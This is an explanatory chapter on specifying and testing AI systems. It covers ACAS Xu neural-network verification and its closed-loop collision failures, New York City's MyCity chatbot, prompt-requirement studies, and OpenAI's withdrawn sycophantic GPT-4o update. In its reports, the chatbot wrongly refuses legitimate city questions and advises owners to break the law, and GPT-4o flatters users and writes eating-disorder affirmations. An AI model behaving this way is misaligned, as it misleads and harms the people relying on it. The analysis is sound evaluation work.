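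The results are also slightly less certain than a mathematical proof, because Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers to save time. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error and corrected it when it grew, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct answer.

Some of the proved properties are weak evidence of safety. Property 3 covers aircraft closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same altitude, they will meet in less than a second, and a strong turn would move an aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. Property 5 requires a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left at a distance of 250 to 400 feet, but aircraft at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart are already in a near mid-air collision, as aviation defines it. Failing these properties would be a reason to distrust a network, but a network that satisfies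 them may still have led the aircraft into the dangerous encounter.

### Collisions in the closed loop

The requirement is that the aircraft must not come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude. To check it, engineers have to study the closed loop, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's path and so the network's next input. Bak and Tran (2022) did this in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, using domain assumptions that favoured the system. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed every advisory instantly, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed.

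They worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They divided all possible near-collisions into about 1.27 million groups by position, heading, speed and other conditions.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier situations to a grid, ran the networks on them and kept only the ones in which the networks would have given the advisory that led to the collision.
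4. They repeated the second and third steps, going back a second at a time.

The system is safe if every trail ends before reaching a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active. If a trail leads back that far, an ordinary encounter can end in a near-collision. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounter without the rounding to confirm the result.

They usually found a confirmed failure in less than a minute. The paper describes four in detail.

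| Encounter | Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder's speed (ft/s) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing paths | 140 | 1,113 | The system turned the aircraft as soon as the intruder was in range, but they still came within 309 feet |
| Intruder overtaking | 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path, and the system turned it back, to within 254 feet |
| Different altitudes at first | 964 | 1,198 | The system kept turning right, and the aircraft were 499 feet apart when their altitudes met |
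| Slow intruder | 111 | 390 | The advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision |

In the last encounter, the intruder passed directly behind the aircraft, so the angle θ jumped from −180 to 180 degrees even though both aircraft were moving smoothly. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the failure. In the first encounter, the same equations of motion show that a strong turn in either direction, held from the first alert, would have kept the two aircraft at least roughly 4,000 feet apart.

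All of this is consistent with what Reluplex proved. None of the ten properties applies at any moment of the first two encounters, mostly because they assume a faster aircraft or a slower intruder. Property 6 allows these speeds, but only when the two headings are almost exactly opposite. Even a much longer list might not have helped, because each property concerns one output of one network. The overtaking encounter went wrong over nearly a minute of turns, most of them weak, and each new advisory could switch to a different network. In the relation D, S ⊨ R, Katz and colleagues proved some statements that belong in S. Bak and Tran showed that R did not follow from the networks' actual behaviour, even with very generous assumptions in D.

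Random simulation would have found some of these failures but probably not others. When Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million encounters at the same altitude, the number used to evaluate the original system, they found an average of 17 near-collisions. In these, the aircraft averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 near-collisions, so most batches of 1.5 million contained none. Comparing average collision rates with and without the system can also hide collisions that the system causes, as in the overtaking encounter, because it may prevent many more.

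Bak and Tran did prove the system safe under narrower conditions, if it rounds its inputs to the grid. One proof covers every intruder speed in the original range but requires the aircraft itself to fly at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 1,100 km/h or more). That is faster than an airliner cruises, so the proof excludes most unmanned aircraft. Another proof took only a minute and used more realistic speeds, 200 feet per second for the aircraft and 185 for the intruder, but it covers only that one pair of speeds.

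### Repairs and a fallback to the table

For the crossing encounter, Bak and Tran suggest letting the system act at a greater distance, which would probably mean retraining the networks. They also suggest an explicit "do not turn" advisory, because an aircraft that is "clear of conflict" may manoeuvre freely. Engineers could avoid the jump in θ by describing the intruder's position with x and y coordinates, as a simpler research system does, since these change smoothly as the intruder passes behind.

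Another option is to round the inputs in the real system as well. The networks would then behave like a large lookup table, and engineers could verify them by running them on every rounded input. This works for a network of any size or type, though rounding usually makes the controller perform slightly worse.

A run-time fallback would leave the networks unchanged but limit when the aircraft uses them. Before the flight, engineers would identify the regions in which the networks provably give the table's advisory. In the air, a simple conventional program would check whether the current situation lies in one of these regions, and use the table if it does not. The aircraft would need to store only the parts of the table for the remaining regions. The single large network disagreed with the table at 2% of grid points, and 2% of 2 GB is about 40 MB. The fallback regions would also need a margin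 around each disagreement, so the real figure would be higher, but it might still fit within 120 MB.

Such a fallback would correct the defect that property 8 exposed, because the network had departed from the table there. It might not prevent the collisions that Bak and Tran found. They tested only the networks, and the table may give the same advice in those encounters. If it does, the fault lies in the table's costs, range or assumptions about other aircraft, and a faithful copy will have it too. Engineers could guard against this by checking advisories against the requirement itself, using a conventional program that predicts both aircraft's paths and rejects a turn that would lead to a near-collision if another advisory would not. That check would also depend on a domain assumption about how the intruder will fly.

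### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still test new methods on the 45 networks. *MUC-G4* (2025), a paper on verifying compressed neural networks, includes them in its benchmarks along with networks that recognise handwritten digits. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the original solver to convolutional networks, which engineers often use for images.

Image networks are harder to verify, partly because they have more inputs. A small picture of a digit has 784, whereas each ACAS Xu network has five. It is also much harder to say what to prove about them, as with the pedestrian detector. Engineers can instead prove local robustness, meaning that the answer stays the same if no input changes by more than a small amount. Katz and colleagues tried this at five points in one ACAS Xu network. At the first point, changes of up to 0.05 in the inputs could alter the advisory, but changes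 of up to 0.025 could not. Such a proof does not show that the original advisory was right.

### Aviation rules in late 2026

Conventional aviation software must trace back to written requirements, which is difficult for a network that learns its behaviour from millions of examples. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* attributes the difficulty to systems that gain their abilities "by learning rather than design", and sets out a path towards assuring them. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research from 2021 to 2024, names collision avoidance as a promising use but finds uncertainty about how to certify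 it. At the end of September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts.

In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed rules for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had yet to respond to them in September, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply these general rules to particular areas of aviation.

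In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) recommends asking applicants for certain information before discussing how to approve a system. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) states that EASA's approach depends on defining the conditions for the whole system and for its learned part separately, but that the agency gives developers no further guidance on writing these definitions. For the ACAS Xu prototype, the answers might look like this.

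| What to specify | For the ACAS Xu prototype |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Keep the aircraft at least 500 feet from others at the same altitude, with few needless turns |
| Operational domain of the whole system | Types of aircraft and airspace, quality of the sensors, how intruders may manoeuvre |
| Operational design domain of the networks | Distances up to 60,760 feet, own speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second, intruder speeds up to 1,200 |
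| Data | The table's 120 million grid points, and the costs and model that produced them |
| Human role | Whether a remote pilot approves each turn |
| Validation evidence | Simulations, proved properties and closed-loop analysis |
| Monitoring in service | Records of advisories and near-collisions, compared with what the table would have advised |

EASA also classifies AI systems by the human's role. At Level 1, the AI assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can act automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. ACAS Xu would be Level 1 if a remote pilot decided each turn, and higher if the aircraft turned by itself. In June 2026, EASA published draft guidance that extends to Level 3 for the first time.

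Manufacturers will also need an agreed way to produce the evidence. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing one, ED-324/ARP6983, which EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls the first international standard of its kind. According to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the first edition covers only supervised learning in models that do not change during service. The ACAS Xu networks would meet both conditions. But the first edition goes no higher than development assurance level C, the middle of five levels, where A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. If a safety assessment placed collision avoidance at level A or B, the first edition would not cover it. EUROCAE still lists the document as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

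## New York City's business chatbot: specifying a language-model component in words

ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories, so engineers could rule some of them out with inequalities. A chatbot built on a language model can receive any question and return any text, so its developers have to describe most of what they want in words. New York City did this for its MyCity chatbot, which answered business owners' questions about city rules from 2023 until early 2026 and sometimes advised them to break the law.

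### From launch to removal

The city's Office of Technology and Innovation launched the chatbot in September 2023 as part of MyCity, a website Mayor Eric Adams had promised would be a "one-stop shop" for city services. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* quotes a press release's promise of "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small businesses, praised the chatbot for being available at any hour without a wait on hold.

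A language model was a reasonable choice for matching owners' questions to the right pages, because owners can word a question in too many ways for anyone to write a rule for each. But a search engine can also find pages, and it shows the city's own text instead of composing a new answer that may contradict it.

In March 2024, The Markup and THE CITY, another non-profit newsroom, published the results of testing the chatbot with questions that a business owner might ask.

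| Question | Chatbot's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| May an employer take a share of workers' tips? | Yes | No |
| May a business refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law from 2020 |
| Must landlords accept tenants on rental assistance? | No | Yes, with some exceptions |

Quartz noted that the city's own website said the third practice had been illegal since 2008. The chatbot's answers also varied. A tenants' lawyer asked whether tenants could withhold rent if a landlord failed to make repairs, and the chatbot answered with a firm no. When reporters asked the same question twice in the same words, both answers were very different from the one the lawyer received.

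The city kept the chatbot online. Adams conceded that its answers were "wrong in some areas", as Brooklyn Eagle's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports, but he promised that his team would fix the problems. His chief adviser compared it to the online map service MapQuest, which made mistakes in its early days and later improved. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the decision to keep the chatbot online "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

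The city's defence has some merit, because real users ask things that no developer would think of. But any employment lawyer could have put the question about tips on a list of tests before launch. While the system was improving, an owner who believed a wrong answer could break the law, and the owner's workers could lose money.

The chatbot's page had always carried a note that it might occasionally produce incorrect content. After the reports, the city labelled it "a beta product" and told users to check every answer and not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. This added a domain assumption, that owners would verify what they read, and largely gave up the original purpose of providing information they could trust. The chatbot also contradicted the notice by answering yes when a reporter asked whether its answers were suitable as professional business advice.

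The city also corrected some answers and seemed to restrict the questions the chatbot would answer. In March 2025 it widened the subject matter again by adding articles from 311, the city's general information service.

Zohran Mamdani, who succeeded Adams in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* reports that building its foundations alone cost nearly $600,000 and that the cost of maintaining it is unclear. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026.

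### What the auditors found

A few weeks earlier, on 30 December 2025, the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, had published an audit of the whole MyCity programme, which had cost over $100 million. The *Audit Report* on MyCity (2025) concludes that the chatbot could not consistently give accurate information. The agency disagreed with all seven recommendations, and it and the Comptroller drew opposite conclusions from much of the same data.

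| Measure | Agency | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Over 95% each week | 84.8% to 92.7% in August 2025 |
| Negative feedback | About 2.25% of all responses | 71% of ratings |
| Limit on the average time to open the chatbot | 30 seconds | 3 seconds |

The two accuracy figures differ because the agency counted only the prompts it had "recorded", while the auditors counted every question users asked. The agency also left out responses that its reviewers had marked as having "room for improvement".

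Both feedback figures come from the same 50 negative ratings. Users asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 answers. Dividing 50 by 70 gives 71%, and dividing 50 by 2,200 gives about 2.3%. The agency divided by all the questions, which, as the auditors pointed out, assumes that everyone who gave no rating was satisfied. But 71% is not a good estimate either, because people who rate answers may be unusually annoyed. The ratings alone are compatible with any rate of dissatisfaction between 2% and 99%.

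The numerical limits that the audit describes concern speed. A city policy requires simple pages to respond in under 3 seconds on average, and in under 5 seconds 90% of the time. Opening the chatbot took more than 24 seconds. For questions about 311 services, the 90th-percentile response time ranged from 12.4 to 16.2 seconds. The agency replied that the policy allows complex transactions an average of 30 seconds. The 30-second limit seems fair for composing an answer, but harder to defend for opening an empty chat window.

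The agency wrote that it "strives for 100 percent accuracy". This is an aspiration, not a success criterion, because it does not state how many wrong answers, or which ones, would lead the city to restrict the chatbot or shut it down.

The agency also reported "nearly zero hallucinations", defining a hallucination as a false or fabricated response, including one based on content outside the two approved sources. This definition does not count refusals to answer, which were common. The agency's own staff examined 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered and found that it had failed to answer 23, including one about who the mayor was. Asked about business licences or rubbish collection, it sometimes replied that it had no information and was limited to New York City government topics, even though both are New York City government topics. Restricting the chatbot may have prevented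 some illegal advice, but it also stopped the chatbot from answering questions it was meant to answer.

In their own tests, the auditors asked the chatbot twice where a restaurant could put its rubbish. It refused to answer the first time and gave a detailed answer the second. A question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old" failed, but one for a "5 year old kid" succeeded. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the result. The auditors warned that this would particularly affect people with learning disabilities or limited English. They did not claim that their tests gave an error rate for all questions.

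Agency officials blamed the inconsistency on the nature of generative AI. Developers can usually make a model's output less random, but that would not make it answer two wordings of a question the same way. The agency's weekly report for August 2025 listed no inconsistent responses, perhaps because of how its staff looked for them. A reviewer who reads each answer once will not notice inconsistency unless two users ask the same thing. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of being right, asking the same question twice will produce one right and one wrong answer in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases.

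The New York City Comptroller's auditors recommended red-teaming, which means making structured attempts to get the chatbot to fail. The agency said it already did this, but its evidence was a one-page summary of a 2023 test, too brief for the auditors to tell whether the test had covered wrong or inconsistent answers. In its written response, attached to the audit, the agency also objected to fixing a list of requirements at the start of a project, because needs and technology change. This view is common and sensible in software development, but it does not prevent the agency from keeping a list of test questions and adding to it every week.

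### The parts of a specification in words

A developer who builds on another company's language model normally cannot retrain it, but can control the system prompt, the source documents and the ordinary code around the model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's question. The source documents supply facts. In a common design called retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds relevant passages in these documents and adds them to the model's input. The surrounding code can block an answer, replace it with a fixed text or hand the user over to a person.

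These parts influence what the model does, but none of them defines what counts as acceptable. An instruction to "answer accurately" is a request that the model may fail to carry out. To define acceptable behaviour, a team needs test cases, a rule for scoring the answers and a threshold for each score. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* expresses this as a formula. Let c be one exact version of the whole system, including its code, data, model and prompt, and let B(c) be its behaviour. With D as the set of test cases, m₁ to mₖ as the scores and τ₁ to τₖ as their thresholds, the system is acceptable if

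mⱼ(B(c), D) meets τⱼ for every j

Every threshold must hold, so fast answers cannot make up for illegal advice. Since c includes everything that affects behaviour, changing one line of the prompt or one source page creates a new version that needs testing again.

A test uses a limited number of cases, so a bad version can pass by luck. The same paper calls a release test sound at level δ if the chance of accepting an unacceptable version is at most δ, which a team might set at 5%.

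### From workers' tips to a release threshold

For the question about tips, the whole chain might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Business owners know the law and follow it |
| Requirement | No owner who asks about tips comes away believing that employers may keep them |
| Domain assumptions | The source page gives the current law, and owners read at least the first sentence of an answer |
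| Specification | If someone asks whether an employer or manager may keep any part of workers' tips, the first sentence is a clear no, followed by a link to the source |
| Test cases | 300 different wordings of the question, plus related questions with other answers |
| Scoring rule | Harmful if the answer states or implies that the employer may keep tips; unhelpful if it refuses or gives no link; otherwise correct |
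| Release threshold | No harmful answers in the 300, and at most 15 unhelpful ones |
| Hand-over | If the search finds no relevant page, or the owner describes an actual dispute, the chatbot gives the contact details of an office that can help |

The wordings should include misspellings, other languages and questions that presuppose the wrong answer, such as "What percentage of the tips can I keep?" The related questions guard against a chatbot that answers no to everything about tips. That would also mislead owners, because New York law lets waiters share tips with the staff who clear tables.

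The number 300 comes from the risk that the city is willing to accept. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep that chance below 5% when p is 1%, the team needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

or 299 tests. A limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000. Someone with responsibility for the service has to choose the limit. If 500 owners a year asked about tips, a rate of 1% would mean that five of them got illegal advice.

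Repeating a few wordings many times would be inadequate, just as a million images of 50 pedestrians would be. Suppose the chatbot always fails on one wording in 20. A test that uses 15 wordings 20 times each has a 46% chance of including none of those wordings, whereas a test with 300 different wordings would almost certainly include some. The team should still repeat some questions to measure consistency.

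If the chatbot can't meet the threshold, the city can still answer questions about tips. A lawyer could write a fixed answer, and the code could display it whenever the model recognises the question. The model would then only identify what the owner is asking, which is the part that needs a language model. It could still confuse topics, but it could no longer make up a rule.

### Requirements missing from the prompt

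A test set covers only the requirements that someone has thought of. Developers often write a short prompt, read a few answers and add an instruction when something looks wrong, trusting the model to fill in the rest. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models fill in requirements that the prompt leaves out.

The researchers studied three tasks: giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining computer code. For each, they collected 20 requirements from published prompts, brainstorming and the mistakes of smaller models, keeping only those that at least one of three human reviewers considered important. A travel adviser, for example, should mention visa rules and warn of bad weather. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements, and the researchers checked the answers against all of them. Another language model did most of the checking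 and agreed with a human reviewer 95.6% of the time.

When the prompt left a requirement out, accuracy was 22.6% lower on average. Even so, in 41.1% of cases the models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They did this most often for formatting requirements (70.7%) and much less often for requirements that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as the weather warning. Developers seem to choose poorly which requirements to write down. The models would have met 65.2% of the requirements from published prompts without any instruction, and only 14.3% of those requirements were conditional. Legal advice consists largely of conditions and exceptions, so a prompt for a business chatbot is likely to omit many of the requirements that matter.

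Compliance with unstated requirements was also less stable across model updates. When Yang and colleagues replaced a model with a newer version from the same family, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A developer who had not written that requirement down would have had no test to reveal the change.

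Writing every requirement into the prompt created another problem, because models then met each one less reliably. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 in the prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, a smaller model from Meta. If GPT-4o's failures had been independent, only about 5% of its answers would have met all 19. Some requirements conflicted, such as making an explanation accessible to beginners while also describing how the code handles errors, but models also met others less often without any obvious conflict.

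The researchers tried to repair prompts automatically. Two general-purpose tools gave inconsistent results, but two new methods that checked each requirement separately raised accuracy by an average of 4.8%. One of these methods removed instructions that the model did not need, which shortened the prompts by 41–45%. A team can therefore deliberately leave a requirement out of the prompt, as long as the requirement stays in the test set.

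These percentages describe old models. The main experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, although the results also held for Google's somewhat newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Current models probably follow long prompts better, and within the study the stronger models met more unstated requirements. The instability may last longer, because a model's behavior without instructions depends on choices its maker can change with every version.

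Yang and colleagues also worked out how many answers a developer must read to discover a missing requirement by chance. To find it with probability p_s, the number is

N = ln(1 − p_s) / ln(1 − p_relevant × p_violated × p_noticed)

where the last three terms are the chances that the requirement applies to a question, that the answer violates it and that the reader notices. Say that one question in 200 concerns tips, the chatbot gets half of these wrong, and the reviewer knows enough law to spot 80% of the errors. The product is 0.002, and a 95% chance of discovery takes about 1,500 answers. At the rate of questions in the summer of 2025, that would have been every answer for about six weeks. If the reviewer asked about tips directly, p_relevant would be 1 and six questions would be enough. This is roughly why reporters with a list of laws could find in a short time what routine monitoring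 might miss for weeks.

### How product teams evaluate their systems

New York's difficulties were not unusual. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) describes ten evaluation practices, based on interviews between February and May 2025 with 19 people who worked on products built with language models, in fields from health care to law enforcement. Twelve of the 19 began with "vibe checks", in which they tried the system informally and judged whether the answers felt right. Seventeen collected feedback from users, and 15 worked with experts such as lawyers. Thirteen used automated tests, though one called standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for the product in question.

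Several doubted the value of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Someone working on a legal research tool said that such ratings couldn't show which of several specific errors had occurred. Users may also approve of wrong answers. In the tips question, an owner who is pleased to read that he may keep his staff's tips might well press thumbs up.

The title refers to the gap between having results and knowing what to do with them, which 17 of the 19 described. One recalled asking colleagues what they would do if the system scored 0.5 for "groundedness", a measure of whether the documents support an answer. The best reply was "we'll monitor for trends", and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Another team learned that a user found its chatbot patronising. This was useful, but the team could not tell from it whether to change the tone, the length or the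 order of the conversation.

Van der Maden and colleagues separate three decisions that teams often conflate: the construct (what matters), the measurement (how to observe it) and the criterion (what level is good enough). The New York agency's construct was accuracy, and its measurement was a weekly percentage. In its response to the auditors, the agency did not set a criterion below 100% with a consequence for missing it.

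A low score on a criterion still does not show whether the fault lies in the prompt, the search, the documents, the model or some combination of them. Testing the parts separately makes the result easier to act on. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer about tips, a team could make three checks in order.

| Check | If it fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source page state the law correctly? | The documents are wrong | Have a lawyer correct the page |
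| Does the search find that page? | The model never received the rule | Improve the search or add common wordings to the page |
| Given the right page, is the answer correct? | The model or prompt is at fault | Change the prompt, use another model or show a fixed answer |

One participant's team in the study similarly linked every test to a requirement, so that when a test failed they could tell which function had gone wrong.

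Van der Maden and colleagues argue that vibe checks are a necessary response to unpredictable systems and that researchers should support them instead of trying to replace them. This is convincing for qualities such as humour or tone, which people have to experience before they can describe, but less so for the law on tips, where a lawyer can write down the correct answer in advance. The study is small, and the researchers recruited people partly through their own networks, so it is better evidence of how teams get stuck than of how many do.

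### A rule about what customers experience

In October 2026 New York's city government, which had earlier run its own chatbot, proposed a rule for businesses that automate customer service (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). Businesses would have to disclose the automation, let customers speak to a person and provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner". Their systems would not be allowed to keep sending people to menus that don't answer the question, or to keep giving irrelevant or incorrect information. Samuel Levine, the city's commissioner for consumer protection, said that companies had used technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds.

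The proposed rule covers phone menus as well as AI chatbots (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*). Failing to tell consumers at the start that they are not dealing with a human would be a deceptive trade practice. A business would also have to connect customers to a human agent quickly if the chatbot cannot do what they ask (Gold, 2026, *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York*).

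These are requirements in Jackson's sense, and they leave the design open, so a company could comply with a better model, a simple menu or more staff. But engineers cannot test "reasonable and timely" until somebody attaches a number to it. California has set numbers for one part of the problem. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, a customer there who asks for a human agent must get one within 15 minutes or an appointment within one business day.

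According to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a commentary on New York's proposed rule, businesses would also have to count the interactions they resolved without a transfer to a person, and those with customers who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. Repeat contacts are a sensible warning sign, because a company that counts only the conversations it kept away from its staff can mistake a customer's frustration for success. But the commentary points out that the required logs can show that a customer reached a person without showing whether that person fixed the problem.

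Both counts are proxies, and wrong answers can improve them. A customer who gives up or believes a confidently stated mistake does not come back within 72 hours. A business owner who read the MyCity chatbot's answer that he could take a share of his workers' tips, and believed it, would have counted as one interaction resolved without a transfer or repeat contact. Someone who knows the law has to read the answer to detect that failure.

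## An assistant trained on user approval: the withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

New York City used its users' ratings to judge its chatbot. OpenAI went further and used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update, released in April 2025, flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

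This behaviour is known as sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it ought to correct or qualify. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a case reported by Bloomberg in which a user posing as someone with an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

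### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model. OpenAI starts with a model that can already predict text, trains it on examples of ideal replies, and then applies reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes replies to a message, a scoring process rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The rating combines several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published behaviour document, and whether users like it. The specified objective is therefore the full set of signals and their weights.

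The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user). One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

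A small example shows how this can happen. A user presents a business plan with a wildly optimistic sales forecast and asks what ChatGPT thinks. Let Q be a reply's score for quality, T its score for likely thumbs-up ratings and M its score for matching the user's remembered tastes. The reward is

R = w₁Q + w₂T + w₃M

where the weights add up to 1. An honest reply scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 on the three signals, and a flattering one 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. (OpenAI's accounts give no weights or scores, so all these figures are invented.)

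| Weights on Q, T and M | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 70%, 30%, 0% | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 70%, 0%, 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40%, 30%, 30% | 0.63 | 0.75 |

The honest reply still scores higher when either new signal is added alone, so a team that tests each change separately would approve both, but together they put the flattering reply ahead. The honest reply is 0.3 better on quality and 0.4 worse on each of the other signals, so it wins only while quality carries more than 57% of the weight.

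### How far ratings are to blame

Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined whether people prefer more agreeable replies, using three public datasets of human choices between replies. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this difference came from cases where the user was right.

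But when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from ordinary users on a public website, while Community Alignment sampled annotators in five countries to study diverse values. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from people judging replies to their own messages, which is closer to the Chatbot Arena setting.

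Other evidence suggests that ratings are only part of the cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three small open models at each stage of training. After training on example replies, but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Removing the thumbs signal would therefore probably not have eliminated GPT-4o's sycophancy. But the study did not test a reward built from a product's own ratings, so it does not rule out OpenAI's explanation of why the April version was worse than its predecessor.

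### Why the tests missed it

Before release, OpenAI ran several kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not block the release |
| Small online experiment | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like the model |
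| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers thought it seemed slightly off |

The online experiment could compare the two versions fairly, but it relied partly on the same ratings that the model had just been trained to improve. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not necessarily that the model served users well. The offline evaluations covered other qualities, but none of those used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Like the reward, none of the quantitative checks lowered a model's score for agreeing when it should not. Goodhart's law is harder to notice when the same measure serves as the training target and the check on the result.

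The testers were the only independent source of evidence. They did not explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because of a few subjective doubts. It released the update, and later described this as "the wrong call". There is good reason to trust experiments over opinions, since most ideas that staff at Booking.com believe in fail when real visitors try them. But an experiment can settle an expert's doubt only if it measures what the expert is worried about.

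A suitable check would have taken little effort. A team could collect claims it knows to be false, have simulated users assert them, and count how often the model fails to challenge them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that works this way. It uses a label for whether each claim is valid, then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It agreed with the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 replies.

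Suppose the old model wrongly agrees with 15% of false claims and the new one with 25%. The rule of thumb for online experiments, with p = 0.2 and d = 0.1, gives

n = 16 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.1² = 256

so about 256 claims per model would probably reveal the difference. A still simpler test asks the same question twice, with the user leaning in opposite directions. If the model sides with the user both times, it is following the user, and nobody has to know the right answer to see it.

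### Withdrawal and new release rules

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see the problem from early usage and feedback. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. In that account, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

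The second account announced new rules for releases:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch.
- Testers' judgements or indirect measurements can be enough to block it, even when the online experiment looks good.
- The release process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even minor updates and explains their known limitations.

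The second rule addresses the decision that went wrong in April, but the published version does not state how strong the doubts must be or who decides. The developers of IDx-DR, by contrast, fixed their thresholds before anyone had seen a result. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better signal than an instant rating, but it can look good because people believe wrong answers, as can the count of repeat contacts in New York's proposed rule.

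### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies met a similar problem earlier, when they ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, shares and time spent looking. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants answered questions about all the tweets in random order. Because each person judged both lists, differences between people could not explain the results.

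The table gives the effect of Twitter's ranking compared with the newest-first list, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
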